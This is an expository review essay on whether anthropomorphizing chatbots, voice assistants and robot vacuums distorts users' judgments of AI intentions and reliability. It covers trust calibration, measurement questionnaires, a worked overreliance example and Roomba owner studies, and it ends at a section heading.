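# Whether anthropomorphizing everyday AI distorts users' judgments of its intentions and reliability

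## What anthropomorphism is and what would count as a distorted judgment

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, such as intentions, feelings or personality, to something that is not human. People do it to pets, gods and clouds, and to the artificial intelligence (AI) in their homes and phones. Owners name their robot vacuums, users call a voice assistant "she", and some confide in chatbots. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* opens with the milder examples of thanking Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and asking the chatbot ChatGPT how it is today. Voice assistants and chatbots are both conversational agents, systems that people talk or write to in ordinary language.

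Anthropomorphizing AI matters more than seeing a face in a cloud because people act on what AI produces. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that users follow the suggestions of systems they treat as human-like, and weigh them much as they would a person's. Anthropomorphizing AI could therefore mislead users in two ways. They may misjudge what a system is trying to do, for instance by taking a shopping assistant's friendly tone for concern, or they may misjudge how often it is right.

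### Human-like design and what users make of it

Researchers who study robots often use the word "anthropomorphic" both for how a machine looks and for what people think about it. Phillips and de Visser (2026) distinguish the two in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*. Human-like design consists of features that a maker builds into a product to mimic people, such as a name, a voice, a face, the word "I" or a warm tone. Anthropomorphism happens in the user, who may or may not respond to those features by attributing human qualities to the product.

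People tend to credit a robot that has a face and a shifting gaze with some kind of mind. But they also ascribe moods and motives to machines that nobody designed to seem human, which Phillips and de Visser call emergent anthropomorphism. *Trusting social robots* (Sweeney, 2022) notes that in some households the Roomba, a robot vacuum, appears to take the place of a pet, with a name and one-sided conversation. Makers also sometimes add human-like features that don't lead users to see the machine as human-like.

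Suppose a researcher gives half the participants a chatbot with a name and the other half the same chatbot without one, and the first group trusts it more. The researcher has learned that the name increased trust, but not whether anthropomorphism was the reason, since a name might simply make the product look more polished. Phillips and de Visser raise the same problem about meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. These have found benefits from human-like robots, but it is hard to know whether the benefits came from the design features themselves or from users attributing human qualities to the robots. Phillips and de Visser expect that design often affects users' responses by prompting such attributions.

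Users also differ in what they attribute. Psychologists divide mind attribution, the judgment that something has mental capacities, into agency (planning, self-control and choice) and experience (feeling, pain and consciousness). Someone can believe that a navigation app plans but has no feelings. Attributing agency probably affects judgments of reliability more directly, because a system that seems able to plan may also seem able to get things right, while attributing experience has more to do with attachment.

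The ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, is the tendency to read more understanding or empathy into a program than its mechanisms justify. It is therefore an error by definition. Anthropomorphism is not, because attributing a human trait to a program can be apt, harmless or wrong, and someone has to check which.

### Why people do it

In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed a widely cited explanation of when people anthropomorphize. It has three factors, one about knowledge and two about motives.

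The knowledge factor, which they call elicited agent knowledge, is based on people knowing much more about being human than about being anything else. When people cannot see how something works, they use the knowledge they have. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review that deals with children and voice assistants, describes this as the same kind of inference people use to guess what goes on inside one another, drawing partly on their own experience and partly on what they know of people in general. Eyes or a voice can be enough to prompt the inference, according to Chicago Booth's *are you looking at me*, an article on Epley's work.

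Effectance motivation is the need to understand, control and deal effectively with one's surroundings. When a machine behaves oddly, its owner can explain the behavior by saying "it's in a mood." Sweeney uses this motivation to explain why people anthropomorphize the Roomba, which has no designed animal features but moves by itself and unpredictably. Sociality motivation is the desire for contact with others. People who feel it more strongly search harder for sources of connection and, according to *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, invent them when necessary.

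If the account is right, anthropomorphism varies with the person and the situation, so an average over all users may hide a strong effect in a few of them. Cause is also harder to establish, since people may anthropomorphize a device because it behaves erratically. If a survey found that owners who humanize their vacuums also report more faults, it would not show whether the humanizing or the faults came first.

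### Computers as social actors

A second line of research suggests that people can behave socially towards a machine without believing anything unusual about it. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people treat computers and other media as they treat real people. The book's publisher, CSLI Publications, lists among its findings that people are polite to computers and respond differently to male and female computer voices. The idea became known as "computers are social actors". *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) described the behaviour as mindless, meaning that people apply social rules out of habit, even while denying that a computer deserves such treatment.

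The politeness experiment, published in 1994, illustrates the argument. It relied on the social norm that people rate someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them than when a third party does. Stanford students read 20 facts about American culture on a desktop computer and then took a 12-question test. The screen showed every student the same score of eight right answers, along with praise for the computer's own teaching. The students then rated the session, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. The experimenters had removed every human-like cue they could, including pictures, sound and the word "I". Students who used the same computer still gave more positive ratings, averaging 5.6 against 4.5, though each group had only ten students.

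*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the experiment with 132 participants at Radboud University and found no difference, with both groups averaging 5.7. Reeves and Nass had predicted that experience would not matter, because human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially, and three decades could not change that. Heyselaar attributes the earlier result to novelty. Few people in the early 1990s had encountered a computer that behaved socially in any way, and the response may wear off as a technology becomes ordinary.

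The replication is strong evidence against an effect as large as the original one, but weaker evidence against a small effect, because Heyselaar chose the sample size to detect a medium one. Heyselaar also suggests that participants may have been polite on both machines because people now assume all computers share data. The desktop program had no voice and did not call itself "I", so it was very different from a chatbot that converses. Heyselaar further suggests that people may stop responding socially to today's chatbots and robots within a generation, but this extrapolates from one familiar device.

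Other work also counts against the simple version of the claim. *One size fits all?* (2026) adapted a test of everyday considerateness for use with robots and found that participants acted less considerately towards robots than people do towards other people. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust in machines, describes an older experiment in which participants ran a pasteurization plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they could hand it to an automatic controller and others to another operator, but the same controller ran the pump in both cases. The decision to hand over depended more on trust when participants thought the partner was automatic. When they thought it was human, the decision also depended on how trustworthy they thought they appeared, which evidently did not concern them with a machine.

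Neither side of this dispute has fully accounted for current chatbots. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the classic experiments typically used single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules, whereas chatbots now adapt to a user and keep a memory of past conversations. These changes might strengthen the social response, but they might also teach users to treat machines differently from people. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a proposal that experienced users gradually replace the habits they learned from people with habits specific to machines.

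Researchers contrast mindless responses to technology with mindful anthropomorphism, a thoughtful and sincere belief that the thing has human characteristics, and earlier findings are mixed on which of them drives social behaviour towards technology, according to the University of Florida's *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users' Social Response to Emerging Technologies*. Saying "please" to a smart speaker shows a habit of speech, but not what the user believes or whether the user would check the speaker's answer. Researchers need both questionnaires and measures of behaviour to find those out.

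### Treating a machine as if it had goals

Even a sincere attribution of a goal need not be a mistake. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Freire and colleagues retell his example of a chess program. An opponent could in principle predict the program's next move from its code or circuits, but it is far more practical to say that the program "wants" to protect its queen or "believes" that a bishop is under threat. The opponent can do this without holding any view about whether the program has a mind, and the stance is justified if its predictions are accurate.

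This suggests looking for the error in the expectations an attribution produces. An owner might think a robot vacuum "wants" to go home when its battery runs low. The owner expects to find it at its dock, and does. The same owner then decides that the vacuum avoids the bedroom because it dislikes the dog. Moving the dog changes nothing, because the problem is a dirty sensor that the owner could have fixed by wiping it. The owner used the same kind of language both times, but only the second attribution led to a false expectation and the wrong repair.

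Some AI products have goals in a nearly literal sense. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals people have specified, with some autonomy and without needing human-like motives. A user can fairly say that such a system is trying to find a cheap flight, but saying that it is trying because it likes the user is a further claim about its motives.

### Two judgments that can go wrong

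Lee and See describe three grounds on which people trust a machine. Performance is what the machine does, including how reliably it does it. Process is how it works. Purpose is why it was developed. In trust between people, purpose covers loyalty and goodwill, and Lee and See think it is the hardest of the three to apply to machines. They write that automation lacks intentions of its own, although it embodies those of its designers. They add that people may still attribute motives to it as it grows more sophisticated and acquires human traits such as speech.

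A judgment about a system's intentions is correct if it matches what the makers built the system to do and how the system goes about it. A user who thinks a shopping assistant puts the customer first, when its maker built it to sell more, is mistaken about its purpose even if its product information is accurate. A judgment about reliability has a simpler standard, which is how often the system does the task correctly. A user can get one judgment right and the other wrong. For example, a medical chatbot's developers may sincerely want to help people and still release a chatbot that is often mistaken.

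Users' judgments of an AI's intentions may also affect their judgments of its reliability. Lee and See cite an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with faith in it, and its predictability came to matter only later. Trust between people often develops in the opposite order, starting from performance and reaching faith in the other's purpose later. Lee and See also draw on research into close relationships, where trust based on an understanding of motives is less fragile than trust based on performance alone. If that holds for machines too, a user who credits a chatbot with goodwill might forgive errors that would have put the same user off a plain tool. This is a conjecture for everyday AI, but it is the most plausible way for a mistake about intentions to lead to a mistake about reliability.

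Sweeney offers a reason to doubt that users take this route very often. Owners of social robots, Sweeney argues, lay a fictional character over what they know to be a product, and can switch between the two views. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Jonathan Tallant, a five-year-old's sister tricks him into believing that his blackboard is communicating with him. Unlike the boy, the owner of a robot pet is only playing along and can still ask whether the product works. Sweeney concludes that trust in such robots has to rest on an independent judgment of their reliability as products. Whether people make that judgment when it matters is an empirical question that a philosophical argument cannot settle.

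An error alone does not show that anthropomorphism distorted a user's judgment, because people can also overrate tools they don't see as human, such as spreadsheets. To show a distortion, a researcher has to compare judgments of equally capable systems and find that users judge more accurately when they attribute less humanity to the system.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Many philosophers reserve the word "trust" for people. In an example Sweeney discusses, a person relies on a ladder while cleaning the gutters, but it would make no sense to feel betrayed if it gave way, since the ladder had made no commitment. Lee and See define trust more broadly, as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something.

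Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting an answer or leaving a machine unwatched. Lee and See place trust and reliance in a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape behaviour. Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next. An operator may trust a system but not use it because switching it on takes too long. In one study they cite, people tended to say they preferred automated aids to human ones, yet they were more likely to disregard the automated aids. Oversight, which is the user's checking, monitoring and correcting of a system while it works, is also behaviour, so observing it is a much better measure than asking users whether they trust the system.

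Calibration is the match between trust and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Either can cause problems. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. Trust can also be about right overall but wrong in the particulars, which Lee and See call low specificity. This happens when someone trusts every function of a product equally although some work much better than others.

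Researchers can measure calibration by the share of wrong outputs that users accept (overreliance) and the share of right outputs that they reject (underreliance). Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is an action rather than a feeling, and that it is usually unintended. They also note that a chatbot's answer may be partly right, or may concern a personal decision with no agreed right answer, which makes reliance harder to measure. The two shares work best for questions whose answers can be checked.

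### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two assistants answer factual questions equally well and differ only in manner, one plain and the other human-like. Users of the plain assistant reject 5% of its right answers and accept 50% of its wrong ones. Users of the human-like assistant reject none of its right answers and accept 80% of its wrong ones. In this example, a user who rejects a wrong answer always finds the right one, and a user who rejects a right answer always ends up with a wrong one.

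| | Plain assistant | Human-like assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 5% | 0% |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 50% | 80% |
| Users' errors per 100 questions if the assistant is right 80 times | 4 + 10 = 14 | 0 + 16 = 16 |
| Users' errors per 100 questions if the assistant is right 95 times | 4.75 + 2.5 = 7.25 | 0 + 4 = 4 |

The human-like manner leads users to make more errors when the assistant is 80% accurate, but fewer when it is 95% accurate. If *p* is the share of answers that are right, the error rate is 0.05*p* + 0.50(1 − *p*) for users of the plain assistant and 0.80(1 − *p*) for users of the human-like one. The two rates are equal when 0.05*p* = 0.30(1 − *p*), which is at an accuracy of about 86%.

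Overreliance is worse with the human-like assistant at every level of accuracy, and its users are also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accept right answers only 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 45 points for users of the plain assistant. Above the break-even point, they still make fewer errors overall because there are so few wrong answers to catch. At 95% accuracy, nearly two thirds of the answers that the plain assistant's users reject are right. Those users make 7.25 errors per 100 answers, while someone who accepted every answer unread would make 5.

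The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might with the dose of a medicine, the break-even point rises to about 95%. A user who does not know an assistant's accuracy, or has not thought about how much harm a mistake would do, cannot tell whether the assistant is above or below the break-even point.

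More trust is therefore a distortion only when it exceeds what the system's reliability and the stakes justify. Trusting people are also not necessarily careless. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which participants who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

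## How researchers measure anthropomorphism and trust

Questionnaires about anthropomorphism can predict people's behavior as poorly as the complacency scale did in Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, and some may not even measure people's beliefs accurately.

### Ratings of human-likeness

Godspeed is a set of five short questionnaires about robots, and many researchers now use it for chatbots too. *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety of robots* (Bartneck, Croft and Kulic, 2009) introduced it for engineers who had been making up their own questions. In the anthropomorphism questionnaire, participants rate a robot from 1 to 5 on five pairs of opposites: fake/natural, machinelike/humanlike, unconscious/conscious, artificial/lifelike and moving rigidly/moving elegantly.

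People tend to give similar answers to the five anthropomorphism items on the Godspeed scale. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, ranged from 0.86 to 0.93 in the studies that Bartneck and colleagues report, well above the usual minimum of 0.7. But consistent answers don't show that the items measure anthropomorphism, since people who like a robot might call it natural, lifelike and elegant for that reason alone. The HRI Scale Database, a George Mason University site, checks questionnaires from human-robot interaction research against a list of good practices. Its entry *Godspeed scale* (2024) scores the instrument at 23% and notes that the scale's creators reported no test of its validity.

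The Godspeed anthropomorphism score also combines judgments about a machine's inner life, such as whether it is conscious, with judgments about how elegantly it moves. Text chatbots don't move, so researchers who adapt Godspeed for them replace some of the pairs. In *I am here for you* (2025), a study of how adolescents see chatbots, one of the five pairs was "communicates poorly" and "communicates clearly". A teenager who thought a chatbot wrote clearly would raise its anthropomorphism score without attributing anything especially human to it.

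Some researchers measure anthropomorphism with a single question. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), participants rated chatbots from 1 (completely machine-like) to 7 (completely human-like). A single rating avoids averaging answers about different qualities, but it leaves each participant to decide what "human-like" means. Bartneck and colleagues had already called a similar single-item measure naive, because a researcher who asks one question cannot check whether people answer consistently.

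Smit (2026), in *The Right Kind of Human-Like*, working with Carolin Ischen and Elizabeth Wang, used responses from 373 participants to separate the things people might mean. A text-based conversational agent can seem human in its appearance, its capacities or its personality. The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people answer alike, to divide each of these further:

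| Kind of human-likeness | Separate measures within it |
|---|---|
| Appearance | A general impression; specific human-like features |
| Capacity | Feeling and desiring; communicating; choosing; thinking |
| Personality | Competence; warmth; morality |

In the results, the capacity to communicate was separate from the capacity to feel and desire. A user can therefore rate a chatbot high on communication but low on feeling and desire, a difference that a single score for human-likeness would hide. Smit and colleagues recommend using these measures alongside direct questions about how human the agent seems.

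### A person's general tendency

The Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ), introduced by Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley in *Who Sees Human?* (2010), measures how readily someone anthropomorphizes things in general. People answer 15 questions on a scale from 0 to 10, such as how far the average robot has consciousness, the average computer has a mind of its own or a television set experiences emotions. Other questions cover animals, mountains and the wind. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* describes 15 further control questions, such as how lethargic the average camera is, which help identify people who give everything a high rating. The HRI Scale Database's entry, *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025), rates the questionnaire at 69%.

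Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley report that IDAQ scores predict how much trust, responsibility and moral concern people extend to an agent. The scores predict rather little for everyday AI. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), they correlated at 0.13 with trust in a language model, or less than 2% of the variation between people, and at 0.01 with reliance on it. In *"Cute Companion" or "Awful Thing"*, a study of robot pets, they accounted for about 6% of the variation in how alive the robots seemed and 4% in how open people were to having one as a companion. The IDAQ can help show whether some people respond more strongly than others to a human-like design, but researchers still need to ask about the particular product.

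The wording of the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ) may affect people's answers. David, Stowe and colleagues (2025), in *The 6-item specific object anthropomorphism scale*, repeat a criticism that people find questions such as "To what extent does the ocean have consciousness?" irrational, though they might have accepted the idea as a metaphor. Their answers would then show how literally they took the question. IDAQ scores can also differ from the results of less direct tests. In *Implicit measures of anthropomorphism*, younger adults averaged 53 out of 150 on the questionnaire and older adults averaged 40, but older adults responded more strongly in a priming task that used apparent animal emotions.

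### Mind-attribution items

Mind-attribution items are questions about a particular system's mental capacities. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) uses a typical set of seven statements, which participants rate from 1 to 7. They cover whether the agent has a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness, desires, beliefs and emotions.

These items come closest to measuring whether users misjudge a system's intentions, but they don't record which intentions users think it has. A user who thinks a shopping assistant intends to help and one who thinks it intends to sell could give the same answer to "the agent has intentions".

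In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 470 American adults without AI expertise to rate large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, on 40 capacities, using a scale from 1 to 7. Capacities such as remembering and knowing averaged 4.68, and a group of mainly emotional and moral capacities averaged 2.63. The group with the lowest average, 1.66, included getting hungry but also being conscious and having intentions.

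Some participants first watched a video, less than five minutes long, that presented language models as companions. They averaged 3.37 across all 40 items, compared with 2.89 for people who saw no video. Videos that presented language models as machines or tools made no clear difference. The way a researcher introduces a chatbot may therefore affect participants' answers too.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a high score. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), participants averaged 2.39 out of 7 on a scale of this kind. The paper calls that moderate, although it is well below the midpoint of 4. When participants described chatbots in their own words, only about 3% called them somewhat human-like.

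### Ratings compared with people's own words

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, collected ratings and free descriptions from the same people. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,100 participants through a survey panel, 200 in the United States and 100 each in Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Brazil. Each participant chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes, in the language of the survey, about everyday subjects such as food. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to pretend to be human.

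Participants then rated the chatbot on ten attributes, using five-point scales. About 68% rated it somewhat or completely humanlike and 25% rated it machinelike. The average rating for human-likeness was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, but 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Some of that gap may exist because people in some countries choose the ends of a scale more readily. Ratings rose with age and then declined. Neither gender nor previous AI use made a significant difference. The finding on previous use does not support Heyselaar's idea that social responses fade as a technology becomes familiar. About 76% said they would prefer a more humanlike system in future.

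The same people also described what made them feel they were or weren't talking to a human. Three of the researchers read a sample of the answers, listed themes, and added attributes from existing scales. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then labelled all the answers.

| | Rated the chatbot this way | Mentioned the theme in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 90% | 8.8% |
| Empathy | 78% | 5.5% |
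| Consciousness | 75% | under 0.5% |
| Conversation flow | no rating | 32.1% |
| Understanding the user's perspective | no rating | 24.4% |
| Response speed | no rating | 22.5% |
| Authenticity | no rating | 18.4% |

Three quarters of the participants rated the chatbot as conscious, yet at most five of the 1,100 brought up consciousness themselves. Mentions of a theme include complaints, so a person who found the replies suspiciously fast counts under response speed. When two researchers independently labelled the same 100 participants' answers by theme, their agreement averaged 0.28 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini's labels scored 0.53 out of 1 when the researchers compared them with their own. The percentages for individual themes are therefore approximate, but labelling errors alone seem unlikely to explain the wide gap for consciousness.

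Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that the scales may have prompted the answers. Someone who has never wondered whether a chatbot is conscious might still give it a high rating when asked after a pleasant chat. Many participants may also have taken "conscious" to mean something like attentive to what they had typed. "Humanlike" could have meant little more than "converses well", which would fit both the themes people raised and Smit's finding that communication forms a separate measure.

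Participants may still have held the belief they recorded, despite the gap. The open questions were about what made the chatbot seem human, and nobody can observe consciousness in a chat window. A person who inferred a conscious mind from the smooth conversation would probably have written about the conversation. Researchers could test this better by asking some participants, before they see any scale, to describe in their own words what they think goes on inside the chatbot.

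Still, the ratings look fragile compared with those from Chen and colleagues, in which consciousness was in the group of items with the lowest average. The samples and wording differed, and Chen's participants had not chatted with the system immediately before answering. But if most people firmly believed that chatbots were conscious, that belief should show up on both questionnaires.

Software can also score how human-like a chatbot's language is, but this measures the chatbot's design rather than the user's response to it. In *Comparing Automatic Metrics with Human Perceptions*, a pilot study of three chatbots, such scores did not match users' perceptions well.

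### Belief, figure of speech or play

An owner who says that a robot vacuum "wants to go home" might mean several things. In *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, Datteri (2024) notes that few studies of robots explicitly ask whether people think the mental states they attribute are real, and sets out the positions a person could take. A realist thinks the vacuum really has a desire. A reductionist thinks the sentence is true because of something that isn't mental, such as a low battery that triggers a return routine. A fictionalist thinks it is true within a story, much as Sweeney's owners of robot pets do. An agnostic has no view on whether the desire is real. An instrumentalist talks this way only because it helps to predict the machine. All of these owners could say the same sentence and tick the same box on a questionnaire.

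Calling a voice assistant "she" is weak evidence of anthropomorphism, because the user may only be matching the pronoun to a female voice. Naming a robot vacuum is also weak evidence, since it does not correlate with ascribing a personality to the vacuum. Counts of names and pronouns therefore measure how people talk about a device and may not show what they believe about it.

People agree more readily with mildly worded statements, but their agreement is harder to interpret. David and colleagues changed their items from "This object can" to "I feel that this object can" to make them sound less far-fetched. They then showed 500 adults a picture of a crocheted toy cactus. About half agreed, at least a tiny bit, that they felt it could be happy or sad, and a tenth that it could do things on purpose. Presumably very few believed that the toy had moods. The Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, another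 scale of the general tendency to anthropomorphize, has the same problem. One item, which *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* quotes, is about wondering whether a computer deliberately slows down after its owner has shouted at it, and people can wonder that as a joke.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tried to separate literal from figurative attributions of mental states. Their 513 participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or an AI-equipped robot. Participants then rated four descriptions of Jarvis's state of mind: that Jarvis knew the water would be polluted, "knew" it (in quotation marks), had information about it, or was aware of it. Stuart and Kneer expected people to favor the weaker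 descriptions for the robot, but the ratings did not differ by type of agent.

This might mean that people attribute knowledge to robots quite literally. However, half the participants had read in the story that Jarvis knew about the pollution, so those who agreed may just have been repeating it. The method would be more convincing if it used a real product and left out that statement.

A study could also ask people to bet on what a machine will do. For example, an owner might say that their vacuum avoids the bedroom because it dislikes the dog. An owner who means it should be willing to bet that the vacuum will go in once the dog has left, while one who is joking will bet that it will stay out until its dirty sensor is cleaned. Paying people for correct predictions gives them a reason to say what they really expect, and the predictions show whether the attribution has led to a false expectation.

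### Trust questionnaires, trust games and advice

Self-reported trust covers several attitudes. In their second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked how much participants trusted the system, whether they trusted its information to be correct, and whether they would trust it more than other humans. Only the second question is directly about reliability. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) describes the Human-Computer Trust scale, which has five components: understandability, technical competence, reliability, personal attachment and faith. If a researcher adds them together, a user who grows fond of a chatbot gets a higher trust score without changing their mind about its accuracy. Some of the correlation between anthropomorphism and trust would then come from how the questionnaire measures trust.

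Researchers cannot use ratings of human-likeness as a measure of trust. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 58 participants talk to versions of a chatbot that differed in warmth and competence. On seven-point scales, participants rated the warmest versions 1.3 points higher than the least warm on human-likeness, but only 0.6 points higher on trust. They rated the most competent versions 2.3 points higher than the least competent on trust, while competence had no significant effect on human-likeness ratings.

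An incentivized trust game measures trust by how much money participants send to an AI, rather than by a questionnaire. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' version, a participant receives 100 points, worth real money, and chooses how many to send. The researchers triple that amount, and the AI decides how much to return. If the participant sends 40 points and keeps 60, the AI receives 120, and if it returns 60, the participant finishes with 120. In the second study, participants sent no more points to the most human-like chatbot than to the least human-like one.

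Participants in this game had something to lose, so the measure fits Lee and See's definition of trust well. But it measures trust in the AI's generosity. The researchers had told participants that the AI was trying to maximize its own points, so someone could reasonably send it nothing and still believe every fact it gave them. The amount sent also depends on how much a person likes to gamble.

Researchers can measure judgments of reliability more directly by recording how far participants accept a system's advice. A participant answers a question, sees the system's answer and then gives a final answer. If the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate how far the participant moved toward the system's answer. Someone who first guesses 200, sees 300 and settles on 250 has moved halfway. To detect both overreliance and underreliance, researchers have to include right and wrong advice and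 record acceptance of each separately. It also helps to record whether participants check the advice before accepting it, for example by opening a source.

Bartneck and colleagues considered observed behaviour much more reliable than questionnaires, but warned that not every internal state shows in behaviour. A participant may accept an answer because they trust it, are in a hurry, or have nothing depending on the result. Paying participants for correct answers gives them some stake in the result, but researchers still have to ask about trust to know why someone accepted an answer.

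### The minimum for showing distortion

A study can show that anthropomorphism distorts judgments of reliability only if it measures which human qualities users attribute to the system, how they rely on it, and how often it is right on the same tasks. Accepting 90% of a chatbot's answers could be sensible or reckless, depending on its accuracy. If researchers give the chatbot a human name but don't measure attribution, they can't tell whether anthropomorphism caused any effect the name had. A trust rating alone doesn't show whether users would have accepted the chatbot's errors.

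The fairest comparison is to randomly assign people to human-like or plain versions of an AI that give identical answers, including the same mistakes. Asking people whether an AI has a mind may influence what they believe, so researchers should ask after the task, or ask only some participants beforehand and check whether the questions changed their behaviour. To study whether users misjudge an AI's intentions, researchers also need a record of what its makers built it to do, and a question specific enough that a user's answer could be wrong.

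## Naming robot vacuums and voice assistants

Since 2006, researchers have interviewed owners of robot vacuums, visited their homes and collected their diaries, sometimes for as long as a year. They recorded how many owners named their vacuums, what else those owners thought about the machines, and how closely they watched a device that often got stuck. The researchers did not compare human-like vacuums with plain ones that cleaned identically, so their work cannot show what anthropomorphism causes.

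### Vacuums placed with families

For *Service Robots in the Domestic Environment* (2006), Jodi Forlizzi and Carl DiSalvo gave Roombas to households and studied how family life changed. The families altered their cleaning habits and rearranged their rooms, and some gave the robot a name and personality traits, as Sung, Guo and colleagues recount in *My Roomba Is Rambo* (2007).

Forlizzi then compared the Roomba with a handheld stick vacuum that cleaned about as well. Over a year, six families in Pittsburgh and Harrisburg kept diaries and took photographs while using one or the other. *Helpful Robot Alters Family Life*, from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), describes a family that called its robot Robby and a woman who said "Excuse me" after bumping into hers. Another woman said her family had named its Roomba Manuel because it had a personality. When asked to explain, she said it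 did a person's work and seemed to have a little intelligence. Manuel's family also appears in the 2006 study, so the two projects are not independent evidence.

The stick vacuum changed nobody's routine, and Experientia's *Ethnographic study of robotic products in the home*, a summary of Forlizzi's paper, mentions social attributions only for the robot. The two machines cleaned about equally well, so cleaning power can't explain the difference. Forlizzi thought it was probably because the robot worked by itself and seemed partly intelligent. But the robot was also much more novel than the stick vacuum, and six families were too few to separate the two explanations.

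The robot evidently didn't need to look human, since a Roomba is a low disk that beeps. Similarly, Niess and Woźniak (2020) write in *Embracing Companion Technologies* that one of them usually greeted the robot vacuum after coming home from work but never became friends with Pepper, the humanoid robot in the office.

### Enthusiasts and other owners

Estimates of how common naming is depend heavily on whom researchers ask. For the 2007 study, Sung and colleagues read 760 messages on a forum for Roomba owners and found 188 that expressed some kind of intimacy with the robot. They used the posts to find people with strong ties to their machines, then interviewed 30 owners in the United States, the United Kingdom, Finland and Austria, 18 by telephone and 12 by email.

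Of these 30 owners, 21 had named their robots and 18 felt the robot had intentions, feelings or unique characteristics. Three listed their Roombas, with names and ages, when the researchers asked who lived in the household. Twenty-seven had changed their homes to suit the robot, a practice owners call "Roombarization". Most of these changes involved moving furniture or lifting wires off the floor, but one owner threw away a shag rug and another bought a new refrigerator with enough space underneath for the robot to clean.

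To find out whether such habits were typical, the same group surveyed 379 Roomba owners online for *Housewives or Technophiles?* (Sung, Grinter and colleagues, 2008). More than 90% of them came through the San Francisco pages of Craigslist, a classified advertising site, and those in the United States were offered a $5 gift card. The survey respondents were far less likely than the forum users to treat the robot socially.

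| | Forum enthusiasts, 2007 (30 owners) | Mostly Craigslist users, 2008 (379 owners) |
|---|---|---|
| Named the robot | 70% | 23% |
| Spoke of it as male or female | 53% | 36% |
| Saw a personality in it | 60% | 12% |
| Changed the home for it | 90% | 48% |

Recruitment probably explains most of the gap in naming. Sung and colleagues chose the forum because they wanted to understand strong bonds, and they warn that their results may not hold for all owners. If 23% of all owners name their robots, those owners would have to be about eight times as likely as the others to end up in the study to make up 70% of the interviewees. That is plausible, since the researchers looked for people who had already written fondly about their machines.

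The two studies also differed in what they counted as seeing a personality. The 2007 study included intentions, feelings and unique characteristics, so an owner whose robot often got stuck under one chair might have qualified. In the 2008 study, owners ticked a box if they had ascribed a personality to the robot. Some of the drop from 60% to 12% may therefore reflect a narrower question.

The Craigslist sample was not representative either. Its members were young and highly educated, and 44% owned at least one other home robot. A few may also have ticked boxes carelessly to get the gift card, even though Sung and colleagues removed duplicate and nonsensical answers. Thirteen reported owning Paro, a baby seal robot for use in nursing, and 11 reported owning an ironing robot that cost over $1,000. When the researchers emailed a 19-year-old who had claimed to own almost every robot on their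 list, the respondent explained that most had been gifts.

Both studies recruited people who still had an interest in their Roombas, which is a more serious problem for questions about reliability. Sung and colleagues say that researchers also need to hear from people who have given up on the robot. Those people probably have the lowest opinion of how well it works, so a survey without them will make owners in general look more trusting and forgiving than they are.

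### Names, personalities and satisfaction

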